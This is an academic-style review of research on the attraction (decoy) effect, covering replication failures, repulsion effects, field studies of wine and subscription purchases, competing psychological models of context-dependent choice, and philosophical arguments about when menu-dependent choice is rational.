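Frederick and colleagues also count that web study, which had 4,033 respondents, as a success for the numerical version, but this depends on how they adjusted the data. In the raw figures, the target's share fell slightly, from 29 to 28 per cent, and 16 per cent chose the decoy. The survey had interrupted people who were trying to read a web page, so the researchers assumed that anyone who chose the decoy was clicking at random and that equal numbers of random clicks went to the other options. After they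 subtracted these clicks, the target's share rose from 10 to 23 per cent. The assumption is plausible, but without it the study shows no violation of regularity.

Another 19 of the 38 studies used more natural options. People tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid with a half-strength version as the decoy, or chose between an apple and an orange with a mouldy orange added. None of these studies found a significant attraction effect. In one, adding a bottle of "Duck Fart Spring Water" reduced the share of people choosing Volvic, the spring water it most resembled, from 70 to 52 per cent. Only 2 per cent chose the decoy, so the competitor must have gained 16 percentage points.

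Frederick and colleagues call a loss like this a *repulsion effect* and suggest that it may be more common than attraction outside abstract experiments. The 19 studies together give little support for this. On average, the target lost 5.9 points and the decoy gained 6.2, so the competitor's share hardly changed. Stable tastes would produce the same pattern if the few people who chose the decoy would otherwise have chosen the target.

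They also tried and failed to replicate five earlier studies that had found the effect with less stylised options, including two by Simonson and Tversky and the perceptual task of Trueblood et al. Across the 38 studies, they found the effect in four of five purely numerical comparisons, in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of the 27 with at least one attribute that people could experience directly.

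In the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research*, Yang and Lynn (2014) reported an even larger set of tests in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They made 91 attempts to produce the effect, across 23 product classes, and got only 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than they expected from the statistical power of their studies.

Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, break these attempts down by format. The effect appeared in 24 per cent of the 37 purely numerical scenarios (about nine) and 4 per cent of the 54 with pictures or verbal descriptions (about two). Chance alone could easily produce two successes in 54 attempts. But most of the numerical attempts also failed to produce the effect, so describing options with numbers isn't enough.

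### The conditions the effect needs

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same issue with *Let's Be Honest about the Attraction Effect*. They argued that many of the failed attempts lacked conditions the effect needs. People must not already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor, and they must be able to see that the target dominates the decoy. The effect is also less likely if people differ greatly in how they weigh the attributes, or if they particularly like or dislike the decoy.

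Some of the natural studies don't meet these conditions. In the hotel study, 13 per cent chose the decoy room, so they presumably didn't see it as inferior. A mouldy orange might put people off oranges altogether. And people who much prefer cherry to grape are unlikely to change their minds because they are also offered watery grape.

People can have such firm preferences even when a group splits evenly between two flavours. Suppose 80 per cent of people have a firm favourite and 20 per cent are undecided, and half of the undecided people would pick the competitor without the decoy. If adding the decoy makes half of those people switch, it changes the choices of only 5 per cent of the whole group. A study of 250 people has a standard error of about 6 points, so it would usually miss an effect of this size.

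However, small samples can't explain the combined result of the 19 natural studies. If their samples were separate, the average change has a standard error of less than 2 points, so a 5-point shift from the competitor to the target should have been visible. The competitor's share fell by only 0.3 points on average.

The results from the wheels are also hard to attribute to people misreading them. Almost nobody chose the decoy gamble, which suggests that people could see it was inferior. In a follow-up study, people's estimates of the chances shown on the wheels averaged 71 and 28 per cent, when the true figures were 73 and 28.

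Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, tried to satisfy Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions with a more realistic choice, between films that people knew by title. Participants first rated films, so the researchers could offer each person a target and a competitor that she liked about equally, plus a decoy that was similar to the target but that she liked less. Trendl (2019), in *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics*, explains that they found similar films using latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that estimates how alike things are from the words associated with them. Participants also judged how similar the films were.

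The effect was almost exactly zero. This is stronger evidence against the effect than another failed attempt with fruit or soft drinks, because the researchers dealt with the main objections in advance. A defender could still reply that a film isn't a bundle of two attributes, so a similar but less-liked film isn't "dominated" in the way that flat C is. If so, the effect would not apply to many everyday choices, including most choices of what to watch.

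The attraction effect may depend more on the type of attribute than on whether it is shown as a number. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visual attributes that people perceive as magnitudes, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that have no natural scale, such as colour. Flavours and film titles also lack a natural scale, which could explain why decoys failed with them. But decoys also failed when the attribute was the shaded part of a wheel, which is a magnitude.

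Rath and Marupudi (2025) write in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* that researchers generally agree the effect is robust with numbers but inconsistent with perceptual options. "Robust" seems too strong, given how many of Yang and Lynn's attempts to produce the effect with numbers failed.

### When a decoy hurts its target

Under some conditions, the decoy reliably makes people less likely to choose the target than the competitor. *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice* (Spektor, Kellen and Klauer, 2022) studied this with 55 people, mostly psychology students. Each option was a pair of partly filled bars, and the three options appeared at the corners of a triangle.

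In one session, the bars represented the two equally likely prizes of a lottery, each worth up to €2, and people chose the lottery they wanted. In the other, they had to pick the option whose bars were fullest overall. Each session had 700 trials, including 124 easy ones that checked whether people were paying attention. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and found repulsion in both tasks. Eye tracking showed that people mostly looked at one option at a time, and that repulsion was weaker among those who compared the options attribute by attribute.

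The researchers measured the target's *relative choice share*:

$$\text{RST} = \frac{P(\text{target})}{P(\text{target}) + P(\text{competitor})}$$

They balanced the design so that this relative share should be one half if the decoy has no effect. The measure leaves out choices of the decoy. Some decoys were very close to the target, and people had only five seconds to respond. If someone picks the decoy by mistake when she would otherwise have picked the target, the relative share falls even though her preference between target and competitor hasn't changed. A relative share below one half therefore doesn't by itself show a violation of regularity. The Volvic result is stronger evidence of repulsion because the competitor's own share rose.

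Even the order of the options can determine whether a decoy helps or hurts. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis by Evans and others of a perceptual experiment in which the three options appeared side by side. Across all six orders, there was a small attraction effect, but it varied widely:

| Order from left to right | Result |
|---|---|
| Competitor, target, decoy | Strong attraction |
| Decoy, target, competitor | Strong attraction |
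| Target, decoy, competitor | Strong attraction |
| Competitor, decoy, target | Weak attraction or none |
| Decoy, competitor, target | Strong repulsion |
| Target, competitor, decoy | Strong repulsion |

Evans and colleagues concluded that people compare the target with the decoy more readily when the two are next to each other. This fits both cases of repulsion, where the competitor stands between them. It doesn't explain why "target, decoy, competitor" produced strong attraction when the reverse order produced little or none. A researcher who always used the same order could have found either attraction or repulsion, depending on the order.

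The layout of a table may also matter. Cataldo and Cohen (2019) found an attraction effect when the layout made it easy to compare options on one attribute at a time, but not when it encouraged people to consider each option as a whole. Liu and Trueblood (2023) used both layouts with numerical descriptions of how long and how difficult various tasks were, and found weak repulsion in both. This also counts against the idea that describing options with numbers is enough to produce an attraction effect.

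Hasan and colleagues tested these factors together in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their research plan before they collected data. This makes it harder to leave out disappointing results or change the analysis afterwards. People chose between apartments described with numbers or graphs, in both layouts and with the options in different orders.

A registered study of apartment choices found a robust attraction effect across its conditions. The effect's strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs but, contrary to Cataldo and Cohen's result, not on the layout. Because the study was registered, selective reporting is an unlikely explanation for the effect. But even the graphs showed each apartment as two measurable attributes, so the study doesn't establish whether the effect occurs when people look at a photograph or taste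 a drink.

### Wine, flights and subscriptions

Laboratory participants usually don't spend their own money and rarely have experience with the products. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in loyalty-card records of 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers of a British grocery chain from August to October 2019. They took prices from the records and measured quality by the average rating on Vivino, a website and app where people rate wines.

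They selected 20 pairs of popular wines that customers bought about equally often, with one wine in each pair cheaper and the other rated higher. They then compared choices within each pair when the surrounding wines were, on average, worse than one of the two on both price and quality. Preference shifted towards the dominating wine by roughly 1 per cent, and by more when that wine dominated a larger proportion of the surrounding wines.

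The records didn't show what was on the shelves, so the researchers inferred each choice set from the wines that customers bought at the same store on the same day. This leaves out any wine that nobody bought that day, and the best decoys are wines that people don't buy. Devine and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Using the average of the other wines also weakens the link to asymmetric dominance. Suppose the target costs £8 and has 4.0 stars, and the other wines, excluding the competitor, are a £6 bottle with 3.5 stars and a £12 bottle with 4.2. The target dominates their average (£9 and 3.85 stars) but dominates neither bottle. The analysis based on the proportion of dominated wines avoids this problem, and its result is in the same direction.

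The main analysis included only purchases of either wine in a pair, so it tests whether their relative popularity changed. It can show a failure of IIA but not of regularity. Stores that stock different wines may also have different customers, which could produce some of the shift without any decoy effect.

The effect was much weaker among customers who bought wine frequently, whose choices were close to an even split. Devine and colleagues suggest that these customers rely on habit or on what they already know about the wines. Vivino ratings may also be a poorer guide to experienced buyers' opinions, in which case these buyers may not see the supposed decoys as inferior.

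Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) ran a large field experiment on an online flight aggregator, a site that gathers offers from many sellers, and found no evidence of the attraction effect among the site's recommended flights. Flight choice would seem a promising place to find the effect, since price and travel time are both numbers.

Kato and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. An artist might offer one plan at 300 yen and another at 500 yen with better rewards. A third plan at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan would be a decoy for it.

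The researchers first looked at artists who had added such plans on their own. The odds that a new subscriber chose the target over the cheaper plan were about 1.7 times as high for these artists as for others. The difference was smaller among users who supported more artists, which resembles the result for frequent wine buyers. But artists who add a new plan may also be doing other things to attract subscribers.

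For the experiment, the researchers therefore emailed randomly selected artists to encourage them to add a decoy plan. Only 4.4 per cent of the 3,485 emailed artists in the analysis added one, compared with 0.9 per cent of the 467 who were not emailed. To estimate how a decoy affected sales, the researchers essentially divided the difference in sales between the two groups by this 3.5-percentage-point difference in take-up. The method assumes that the emails affected sales only by leading artists to add decoys.

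Kato and colleagues misread their estimate when they report that a decoy raised sales by about 5.7 per cent for artists in the middle half of the sales range. The estimate is a coefficient of 5.75 with the natural logarithm of sales as the outcome, which implies that sales rose more than 300-fold. An increase of 5.7 per cent would correspond to a coefficient of about 0.055.

The estimate for the whole sample is 5.43, with a p-value of 0.054. Multiplied by the difference in take-up, it implies that sales were about 21 per cent higher across the whole group that received emails. It isn't credible that the 3.5 per cent of artists who added a plan because of the emails produced all of this increase. Some of it may be due to chance, or the emails may have prompted artists to post more or promote their work. The researchers also excluded artists without sales before or after the intervention, which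 could have made the two groups less comparable.

The detailed results don't look much like an attraction effect either. If the decoy had moved subscribers from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan, the average payment should have risen, but the estimated increase in sales came from having more subscribers. A more direct test of how much new subscribers paid across the two original plans found no significant change in the whole sample and a barely significant rise in one of three subgroups. The experiment therefore provides little reliable evidence for or against the effect.

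### When to expect the effect, and how large it is

The attraction effect is most likely when people have no strong preference between the target and the competitor, can easily see that the decoy is worse than the target, and compare the two on attributes with a clear scale. Even then, it often doesn't appear. Successful numerical experiments can produce shifts of 10 to 25 points, but these figures overstate the likely shift in a new experiment because they exclude failed attempts. For familiar products that people see or taste, the best estimate is close to zero. The wine study suggests a shift of about one point in a real shop, if the decoys caused it.

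The size of the effect may also depend on how people make the decision. Kato and colleagues review several studies in which the effect was stronger among people who relied on intuition or were mentally tired. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2024) report that it declines as people revise their first choices. The effect may therefore be larger in an experiment that requires a quick, one-off decision than in a shop.

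The most famous figures are much higher than any of these estimates. Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational* (2008) describes a class of business students in which a decoy raised the target's share from 32 to 84 per cent. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan had reported a rise from 43 to 72 per cent with the same example. Frederick and colleagues could not replicate the result.

The soda kiosk meets many of the conditions for the attraction effect. The prices are numbers, the sizes are easy to rank, and the medium and the large can be listed side by side on the board. An occasional customer with no firm habit might well switch to the large, but a regular who buys a small soda every day probably won't.

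## Psychological models of how comparison changes value

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations of what a decoy changes in the attraction effect, given that the target itself stays the same. In *rescaling* models, the available options affect how much a given difference in price or size matters. In *accumulation* models, people make many small comparisons before they choose, and a new option changes which comparisons they make. In *reason-based* models, people look for a decisive argument for one option, and the decoy provides one.

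All three can produce the basic attraction effect, so observing it doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ more on where a decoy has to lie and on what happens when the added option is better than its neighbour. Whether any of these mechanisms serves people well is a separate question, but *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* argues that the resulting reversals can.

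### Dividing by the range

People seem to judge a difference against the range of values they have seen. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, describe an experiment in which people rated apartments based on rent and commuting time. The difference in appeal between a 10-minute and a 26-minute commute was smaller when the commutes ranged from 1 to 50 minutes than when they ranged from 10 to 26. Those 16 minutes are about a third of the wider range and all of the narrower one.

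*Range normalisation* turns this into a rule. The person divides each attribute by its range, which is the gap between the highest and lowest values in the choice set, and adds up the results:

$$U(A) = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Suppose option A scores 8 on one attribute and 4 on another, and option B scores 4 and 8. Decoy D scores 7 and 2, so A dominates it but B does not.

| Option | Attributes | Total without D | Total with D |
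|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 4) | 8/4 + 4/4 = 3 | 8/4 + 4/6 = 2.67 |
| B | (4, 8) | 4/4 + 8/4 = 3 | 4/4 + 8/6 = 2.33 |
| D | (7, 2) | not offered | 7/4 + 2/6 = 2.08 |

Adding D widens the range of the second attribute from 4 to 6 and leaves the range of the first at 4. B's four-point lead on the second attribute therefore counts two thirds as much as before, while the weight of A's lead on the first is unchanged.

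This breaks IIA, but it breaks regularity only if the person responds sharply to differences in the totals. If we use the totals as utilities in the logit formula, A's share falls from 50 to 44 per cent because D takes 24 per cent. If we multiply the totals by five first, D takes only 4 per cent and A's share rises to 80 per cent.

Range normalisation predicts that a decoy at (7, 4), which is worse than A only on A's strong attribute, should have no effect because it widens neither range. A decoy at (7, 0) should help A more than D does. An option at (9, 5), which is better than A on both attributes, should hurt A because it widens the range on A's strong attribute.

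Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, give a physical reason to expect something like this. A neuron can fire only between zero and a few hundred times a second. If the brain represents value by firing rate, it has to fit the values of the available options into that range, so a wider spread of prices leaves less of the range for each dollar.

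They tested the idea with gambles. For each person, they found the prize that made a 30 per cent chance of winning as attractive as a 70 per cent chance of $20. They then showed those two gambles with a third for eight seconds, removed one of the three, and gave the person two seconds to choose between the remaining two. On most trials they removed the third gamble, but it still affected the choice. People chose one of the original gambles more often when the third had been worse than it on both prize and probability, and less often when the third had been better on both.

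Gambles far from the original pair had a strong effect, and close ones had no detectable effect. This fits range normalisation better than an earlier model by Tversky and Simonson, in which people compare every pair of options and close decoys matter most.

But the range can't be the whole explanation. Adding an extreme option at (12, 0) to A and B makes A the compromise, but it also doubles both ranges to 8. All three options then score 1.5, so A gains no advantage. *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns* also found that decoys shifted preferences in much the same way in a control condition and in one that manipulated the range.

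### Dividing by the average

*Divisive normalisation* is a related idea from neuroscience. Neurons in vision and other senses scale their responses to the context, and some researchers think the brain treats value in the same way. In the plainest version, it divides each value by the average for that attribute across the choice set, plus a small constant c:

$$u_i(A) = \frac{A_i}{\text{mean}_i + c}$$

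In the worked example, this gives the opposite result from dividing by the range, although the two methods are similar. D's low value on the second attribute widens the range but lowers the average from 6 to 4.67. Dividing by a smaller number gives that attribute more weight, which helps B. With c = 0, A scores 2.12 and B scores 2.35, so the decoy favors B instead of A.

The *adaptive gain* model avoids this. It takes the difference between each value and the average, then passes it through an S-shaped curve:

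$$u_i(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{A_i - \text{mean}_i - c_i}{s}\right)}$$

Here s sets how gradual the curve is, and c now shifts its midpoint. With s = 1 and no shift, A and B both score 1 without D, and adding D puts A ahead by 1.18 to 1.05. The curve is steepest near the average. When D lowers the second average, A's 4 goes from well below it to just below it, so A's score rises much more than B's, whose 8 was already near the top of the curve.

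Dividing by the average also implies that a valuable third option makes the other two harder to tell apart, because it shrinks the difference between them. Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, note that one attempt to replicate this effect failed and some experiments found the opposite. They reanalysed five of the datasets behind that dispute, in which 144 people chose between two gambles while a third was visible but unavailable.

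The supposed benefit of a valuable third gamble also appeared in matched trials with no third gamble, so the gamble can't have caused it. More valuable third gambles had tended to appear alongside easier choices. After correcting for this, Cao and Tsetsos found a modest effect in the direction that normalisation predicts, but ordinary decoy effects may account for it. An inferior gamble close to the better option made people more accurate, and a superior one made them less accurate.

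### Decision field theory

Accumulation models describe how a choice develops over time. The 2001 version of decision field theory for three or more options was the first to produce the similarity, compromise and attraction effects together.

In this theory, the person attends to one attribute at a time. Preference for each option rises or falls according to how the option compares on that attribute with the average of the others, and then attention may switch to another attribute. Meanwhile, the options inhibit one another, and more similar options do so more strongly. The person chooses when preference for one option gets far enough ahead.

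The totals for the red bus and the blue bus rise at the same moments, so the buses split their wins and the car keeps its own. A compromise option is close enough to both extremes to inhibit them. When it is behind, both extremes tend to do well, so they split their wins too. A dominated decoy's total keeps falling until it is negative. Inhibition from a negative total boosts other options, mostly the target, which is the decoy's close neighbour.

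Critics objected that this relies on negative activity, which is hard to find in neurons, although a neuron can drop below its usual firing threshold. They also derived the odd prediction that adding a second decoy, even worse than the first, should reduce the target's share. The second decoy should boost the first, which should then inhibit the target. According to Noguchi and Stewart, nobody had tested this prediction by 2018.

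### Decision by sampling

Noguchi and Stewart's own model replaces these quantities with a tally. Someone choosing a car compares one attribute at a time. For example, she compares one car's price with another price, and if the first is clearly better, that car gets one point, however large the difference. She continues until one car's tally is far enough above the average. With Noguchi and Stewart's settings, this takes only about 2.5 comparisons.

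She doesn't evaluate every car equally often. The chance that she picks out car A's value on attribute i is proportional to its total similarity to the other values she has in mind:

$$\sum_{X_i} \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|A_i - X_i|}{X_i}\right)$$

The number α, which Noguchi and Stewart set to 3, controls how much similarity matters. The distances are fractions because people often judge differences that way. Many would make an extra trip to save $5 on a $15 purchase but not on a $125 one. Small differences may also go unnoticed. A value that is 10 per cent better wins a comparison half the time, and one that is 20 per cent better nearly always wins.

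Suppose car A does 40 miles per gallon and costs $24,000, and car B does 32 and costs $18,000. The model makes these a tie. Then car C arrives, which does 50 miles per gallon and costs $32,000. B beats both of the others on price, C beats both on fuel, and A beats B on fuel and C on price. Each car therefore wins two of its four possible comparisons. If the person is equally likely to compare a car with either of the other two, the model gives these figures:

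| | A (middle) | B (cheapest) | C (most efficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons that evaluate this car | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Share of comparisons that give it a point | 20% | 16% | 14% |

Option A collects points fastest only because it is closest to the other options and is therefore evaluated most often. This produces a compromise effect even in someone who doesn't particularly like middle options or need to justify choosing one.

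A dominated decoy brings the target more wins as well as more attention, because the target can beat the decoy on both attributes and the competitor can beat the decoy on only one. The similarity effect arises because people often compare two near-copies with each other but overlook the differences between them, so neither option earns points from those comparisons.

People can also compare options with values from outside the choice set. Stewart and colleagues ran an experiment outside a supermarket in which shoppers chose between a 55 per cent chance of 50p and a 15 per cent chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between 50p and £1.50, the more likely she was to choose the £1.50 gamble. In the model, this is because £1.50 is higher than each of those prices, while 50p is lower. A model that rescales only the options on offer would not predict this effect.

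Memory can also weaken a decoy's effect. Someone who knows the market compares each option with many remembered values, so the few comparisons that involve the decoy matter less. This could explain why the effect was weakest among the wine buyers who bought most often.

### Where people look

Eye movements give some direct evidence of how people compare options. In an earlier experiment, Noguchi and Stewart tracked people's eyes as they chose among three products. People tended to look back and forth between two options on one attribute before moving on. Their gaze moved most often between the target and the decoy in attraction sets, between the compromise and each extreme in compromise sets, and between the near-copies in similarity sets.

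These eye movements are hard to reconcile with the idea that people work out a total for each option separately. But they aren't an independent test of decision by sampling, because Noguchi and Stewart built the model to fit them. The better test is whether a model built this way also predicts choices.

In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022) tracked the gaze of 40 people as each made 225 choices among three gambles. In attraction trials, people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their looking time on the target than on the competitor, and chose it 12 points more often. In compromise trials, the gap was 2.2 points in looking time and about 5 points in choices, though the gap in choices could be due to chance.

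Molter and colleagues then fitted a model in which evidence for an option accumulates more slowly while the person is looking elsewhere. It described the choices better than the standard alternatives, even though it was not designed to produce context effects. However, it underestimated the attraction effect in the people who showed it most strongly. To fit those people's choices, they had to add inhibition between similar options, as in decision field theory. Gaze therefore seems to be part of the mechanism, but a 1.4-point difference in looking time is too small to explain the largest effects. People may also look longer at an option because they already favour it.

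### Choosing by reasons

Simonson's idea that people choose what they can defend applies to decoys as well as compromises. "It's better than that one in every way" is a good argument because it holds whatever the listener's tastes.

If so, the attraction effect should grow when people expect to defend their choices. Simonson tested this in his compromise experiment, where half the students expected the class to evaluate their choices and the rest were promised confidentiality. The table shows the share of students who chose each option, first when that option dominated a decoy and then when its rival did.

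| Option | Choices confidential | Class would evaluate choices |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer, quality 65 | 42%, 26% | 44%, 11% |
| $2.80 beer, quality 75 | 67%, 57% | 87%, 53% |
| Car with better ride, 24 miles per gallon | 59%, 29% | 65%, 17% |
| Car with worse ride, 33 miles per gallon | 69%, 31% | 83%, 34% |

The average gap between the two shares was about 24 points in private and 41 points when students expected scrutiny. The interaction was statistically significant, and an earlier pilot with 147 students found the same. Neither rescaling nor tallying predicts this without an extra assumption, such as that scrutiny makes people compare more carefully.

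Other parts of the study also support the explanation. A separate group of 100 students expected that choosing a dominating option would attract less criticism and be easier to justify. One of the students who thought aloud had rated the importance of distance as 10 out of 10 and that of variety as 4. The student first chose the nearest supermarket, then switched to a more distant one after noticing that it was better than a third on both distance and variety.

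The compromise effect fits less well. It was stronger in the pilot when participants expected to be evaluated, but not reliably so in the main study. Simonson points out that the warning about evaluation was less convincing at two of the three universities, and that the difference was significant at his own. This could explain the main study's result, but a finding from one subgroup, chosen after the fact, is weak support.

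Most of the attraction effect also remained when choices were confidential. Simonson replies that people want to justify their choices to themselves as well. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute with private choices. Reports of the effect in honeybees and slime moulds, if they hold up, must have another explanation.

### Mapping the decoy's influence

Most experiments place a decoy in a few positions where researchers already expect an effect. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) tested decoys across the full range of positions in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*. Participants first guessed the monthly rents of 250 houses from photographs. They then ranked three houses at a time by value for money, each shown with an asking rent, and earned a bonus for rankings that matched their own guesses.

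Two of the houses always came from the same two combinations of quality and rent. House A was modest and cheap, and house B was better and more expensive. The third house could come from any of 100 combinations. People ranked all three, which showed whether they preferred A or B even when the third house was the best.

The analysis covered 189 people. An inferior house shifted preference towards the neighbour that dominated it, and a superior house shifted preference away from the neighbour it dominated. Dumbalska and colleagues call the second pattern repulsion, but in the previous section repulsion meant that an inferior decoy makes people less likely to choose its target. They also found a compromise effect but no similarity effect on average. The shifts were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

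People with a strong attraction effect usually had a strong compromise effect (a correlation of 0.72) and a weak or reversed similarity effect (−0.46). Dumbalska and colleagues conclude that the three effects share one cause, and report in support that a single factor explains 95 per cent of the variation across people's maps. This figure may be weaker evidence than it seems, because people preferred B about 70 per cent of the time on average, wherever the third house was, and the researchers describe no step that removes this overall preference. If it stayed in the data, one factor would account for most of the variation even if decoys worked in several ways.

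The adaptive gain model reproduced the maps closely. On trials not used for fitting, it clearly outperformed range normalisation and two versions of divisive normalisation. This is evidence that people judge values relative to the average of the set rather than its range, at least for houses. A model that raises values to a power before normalising them did equally well.

The map is also hard to explain by dominance alone. A theory based only on dominance predicts an abrupt change where the target starts to dominate the decoy, but a smooth curve fitted the data well. The correlations between effects are less decisive. In decision by sampling, a higher α strengthens the attraction and compromise effects and weakens the similarity effect, so differences in α between people would produce the same pattern. People who care about justification might well be drawn to both dominating and middle options.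 Dumbalska and colleagues compared normalisation models only with one another, so their result doesn't show that normalisation explains the data better than accumulation.

### Reversals and flexible parameters

Each kind of model has trouble with some of the evidence.

| Model | What it handles badly |
|---|---|
| Range normalisation | The compromise effect; inferior decoys that hurt their target |
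| Adaptive gain | Effects of expected scrutiny, remembered prices and screen order |
| Decision field theory | Remembered prices; familiarity with the product; polarization |
| Decision by sampling | Polarization; the full size of the attraction effect |
| Choice by reasons | The size of any effect; effects in perceptual tasks and animals |

Nearly all of these models have trouble explaining polarization, in which a new middle option takes share mostly from one of the two extreme options. Noguchi and Stewart point out that polarization conflicts with the compromise effect, so a model that explains one needs something extra to explain the other.

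Reversals of the attraction effect are even harder to explain. Under range normalisation, a decoy that only the target dominates can never hurt the target, yet Spektor and colleagues found that it can. Another accumulation model, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, can produce such reversals after small changes to the options' attributes. Noguchi and Stewart listed this as a criticism in 2018 because they knew of no reversed attraction effect. After the later experiments, it looks more like an advantage, but only if the model predicts when the reversal will happen.

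The evidence on superior options also conflicts. Soltani, Dumbalska, Cao and their colleagues all found that a superior option makes people less likely to choose its inferior neighbour. But other researchers have reported a *phantom decoy effect*, in which people who learn that a superior option is unavailable become more likely to choose its inferior neighbour. Decision by sampling can produce this effect, but only with a higher α than Noguchi and Stewart use for everything else. The adaptive gain model is similarly flexible, producing a compromise effect when the midpoints of its curves move in one direction and the reverse when they move in the other.

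A model gains little support from fitting a result if it could also have fitted the opposite result. Noguchi and Stewart's own comparison of three models illustrates the problem. They collected choices among consumer products from 503 people, excluded 150 who had chosen a dominated option in a check question, and fitted decision field theory, the ballistic accumulator and decision by sampling to the rest. The models predicted the choices about equally well, although they describe quite different processes. The exclusions may also have enlarged the attraction effect, since people who don't notice that one option dominates another are the least likely to respond to a decoy.

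Predictions made with fixed parameters are more informative. Noguchi and Stewart used one set of values for nearly every effect they simulated, which counts in their model's favour. Dumbalska and colleagues derived a new prediction from simulations of the adaptive gain model: people with a positive compromise effect should respond more to inferior options than to superior ones, and people with a reversed compromise effect should do the opposite. The two measures were correlated (0.57), as the model implied, but they checked this in the same data they had used to choose the model.

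## When it is reasonable for the choice set to matter

Knowing how a decoy influences people doesn't settle whether they are making a mistake. The case for calling it a mistake rests on a short argument:

1. Each option has a value to the person, and this value doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. A rational person picks the available option with the highest value.
3. Therefore, if she picks A over B and then C becomes available, she may switch to C, but she has no reason to switch to B.

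Economists call this conclusion *Chernoff's condition*, and Morgenbesser broke it when he switched to blueberry pie after hearing about the cherry. For choices that vary from one occasion to the next, the same argument supports regularity but not IIA. The commuter with the red and blue buses violates IIA even though she travels the way she most wants to every morning.

Unless options are tied, the conclusion follows from the premises. Someone could object to the second premise because some people settle for an option that is good enough, but most of the dispute about choice sets is about the first.

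### A menu, a fruit tray and an invitation

The earliest counterexamples known to Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, come from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In one, a diner orders fish from a menu that lists steak and fish. The waiter then tells him that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. He likes steak, but a mediocre kitchen would ruin it, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

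Suppose a diner values a good steak at 10, fish at 6 and a ruined steak at 0. If he thinks the kitchen has an even chance of being good, steak is worth 5 on average and he orders fish. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises that chance to 80 per cent, steak is worth 8 on average and he orders it. He values each outcome the same as before, but now thinks the steak is more likely to be good.

The economist Amartya Sen added two more cases in 1993. A guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple, and takes a pear. If there had been a second apple, he would have taken an apple, but he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. In the other case, a man invites a woman he has only just met to tea, and she accepts. He then mentions that they could also take cocaine, and she goes home instead. (Bhattacharyya and colleagues tell it with coffee and marijuana.)

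As with the menu, the woman learns something from the extra offer, in this case about the man inviting her. She always cared what sort of person she was having tea with, and if a friend had told her the same thing beforehand, she would have declined the tea even when it was the only invitation. The guest at the party, however, already knows all about the apple. He objects to taking the last one, which he can't describe without mentioning the rest of the tray.

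Such norms can concern fairness as well as manners. Luce and Raiffa imagine an arbitrator who compares how far each side falls short of the most it could have got. Suppose she is dividing £10 and gives each side £5, so that both fall £5 short. Then a new rule caps the first side's share at £5. If she kept the same split, the first side would have its maximum and only the second would fall short. To keep the two shortfalls equal, she has to give the first side £2.50 and the second £7.50. She now rejects the original split even though it is still possible. Many people would find this idea of fairness strange, but she is applying it consistently.

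A choice set can also change what an act means. The philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. He has learned nothing new about his home, and etiquette doesn't forbid him to stay there. He would feel like a coward even if nobody else knew about the mountaineering trip, whereas Sen's guest could comfortably eat the last apple if he were alone in his own kitchen.

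Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a political case of the same kind. Someone reads the government's newspaper while many others are on sale. When the government bans every newspaper except its own and one that is fairly friendly to it, she stops reading newspapers in protest.

### What a product range tells a customer

The diner's reasoning also applies to shopping for products such as cameras and calculators. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, argues that fully rational consumers could produce the compromise effect by using the market to work out what they want. According to *Extending Compromise Effect Models*, this argument assumes that people are unsure how much they value particular features but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's, and that they treat the choice set as evidence about those other people and the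 market.

A camper feels the cold about as much as most people do but doesn't know what temperature rating she needs. A shop sells two sleeping bags, rated to 5°C and 0°C, and she can't decide between them. If the shop also sells one rated to −5°C, she can infer that a fair number of campers want something warmer than the 0°C bag. That puts the average camper, and therefore her, somewhere near 0°C, so she buys the 0°C bag. Her reasoning is sound as long as the shop stocks what its customers need. If the owner stocked the warmest bag just to make the 0°C bag look moderate, the selection would mislead her.

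Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, models the owner's side of this. Firms choose their products knowing that customers will draw conclusions from them, and customers take into account that firms do this. The compromise effect can survive in equilibrium if firms and customers know suitably different things. A firm may even stock what Kamenica calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality. So customers' inferences can be rational even though the firm chose its range with those inferences in mind.

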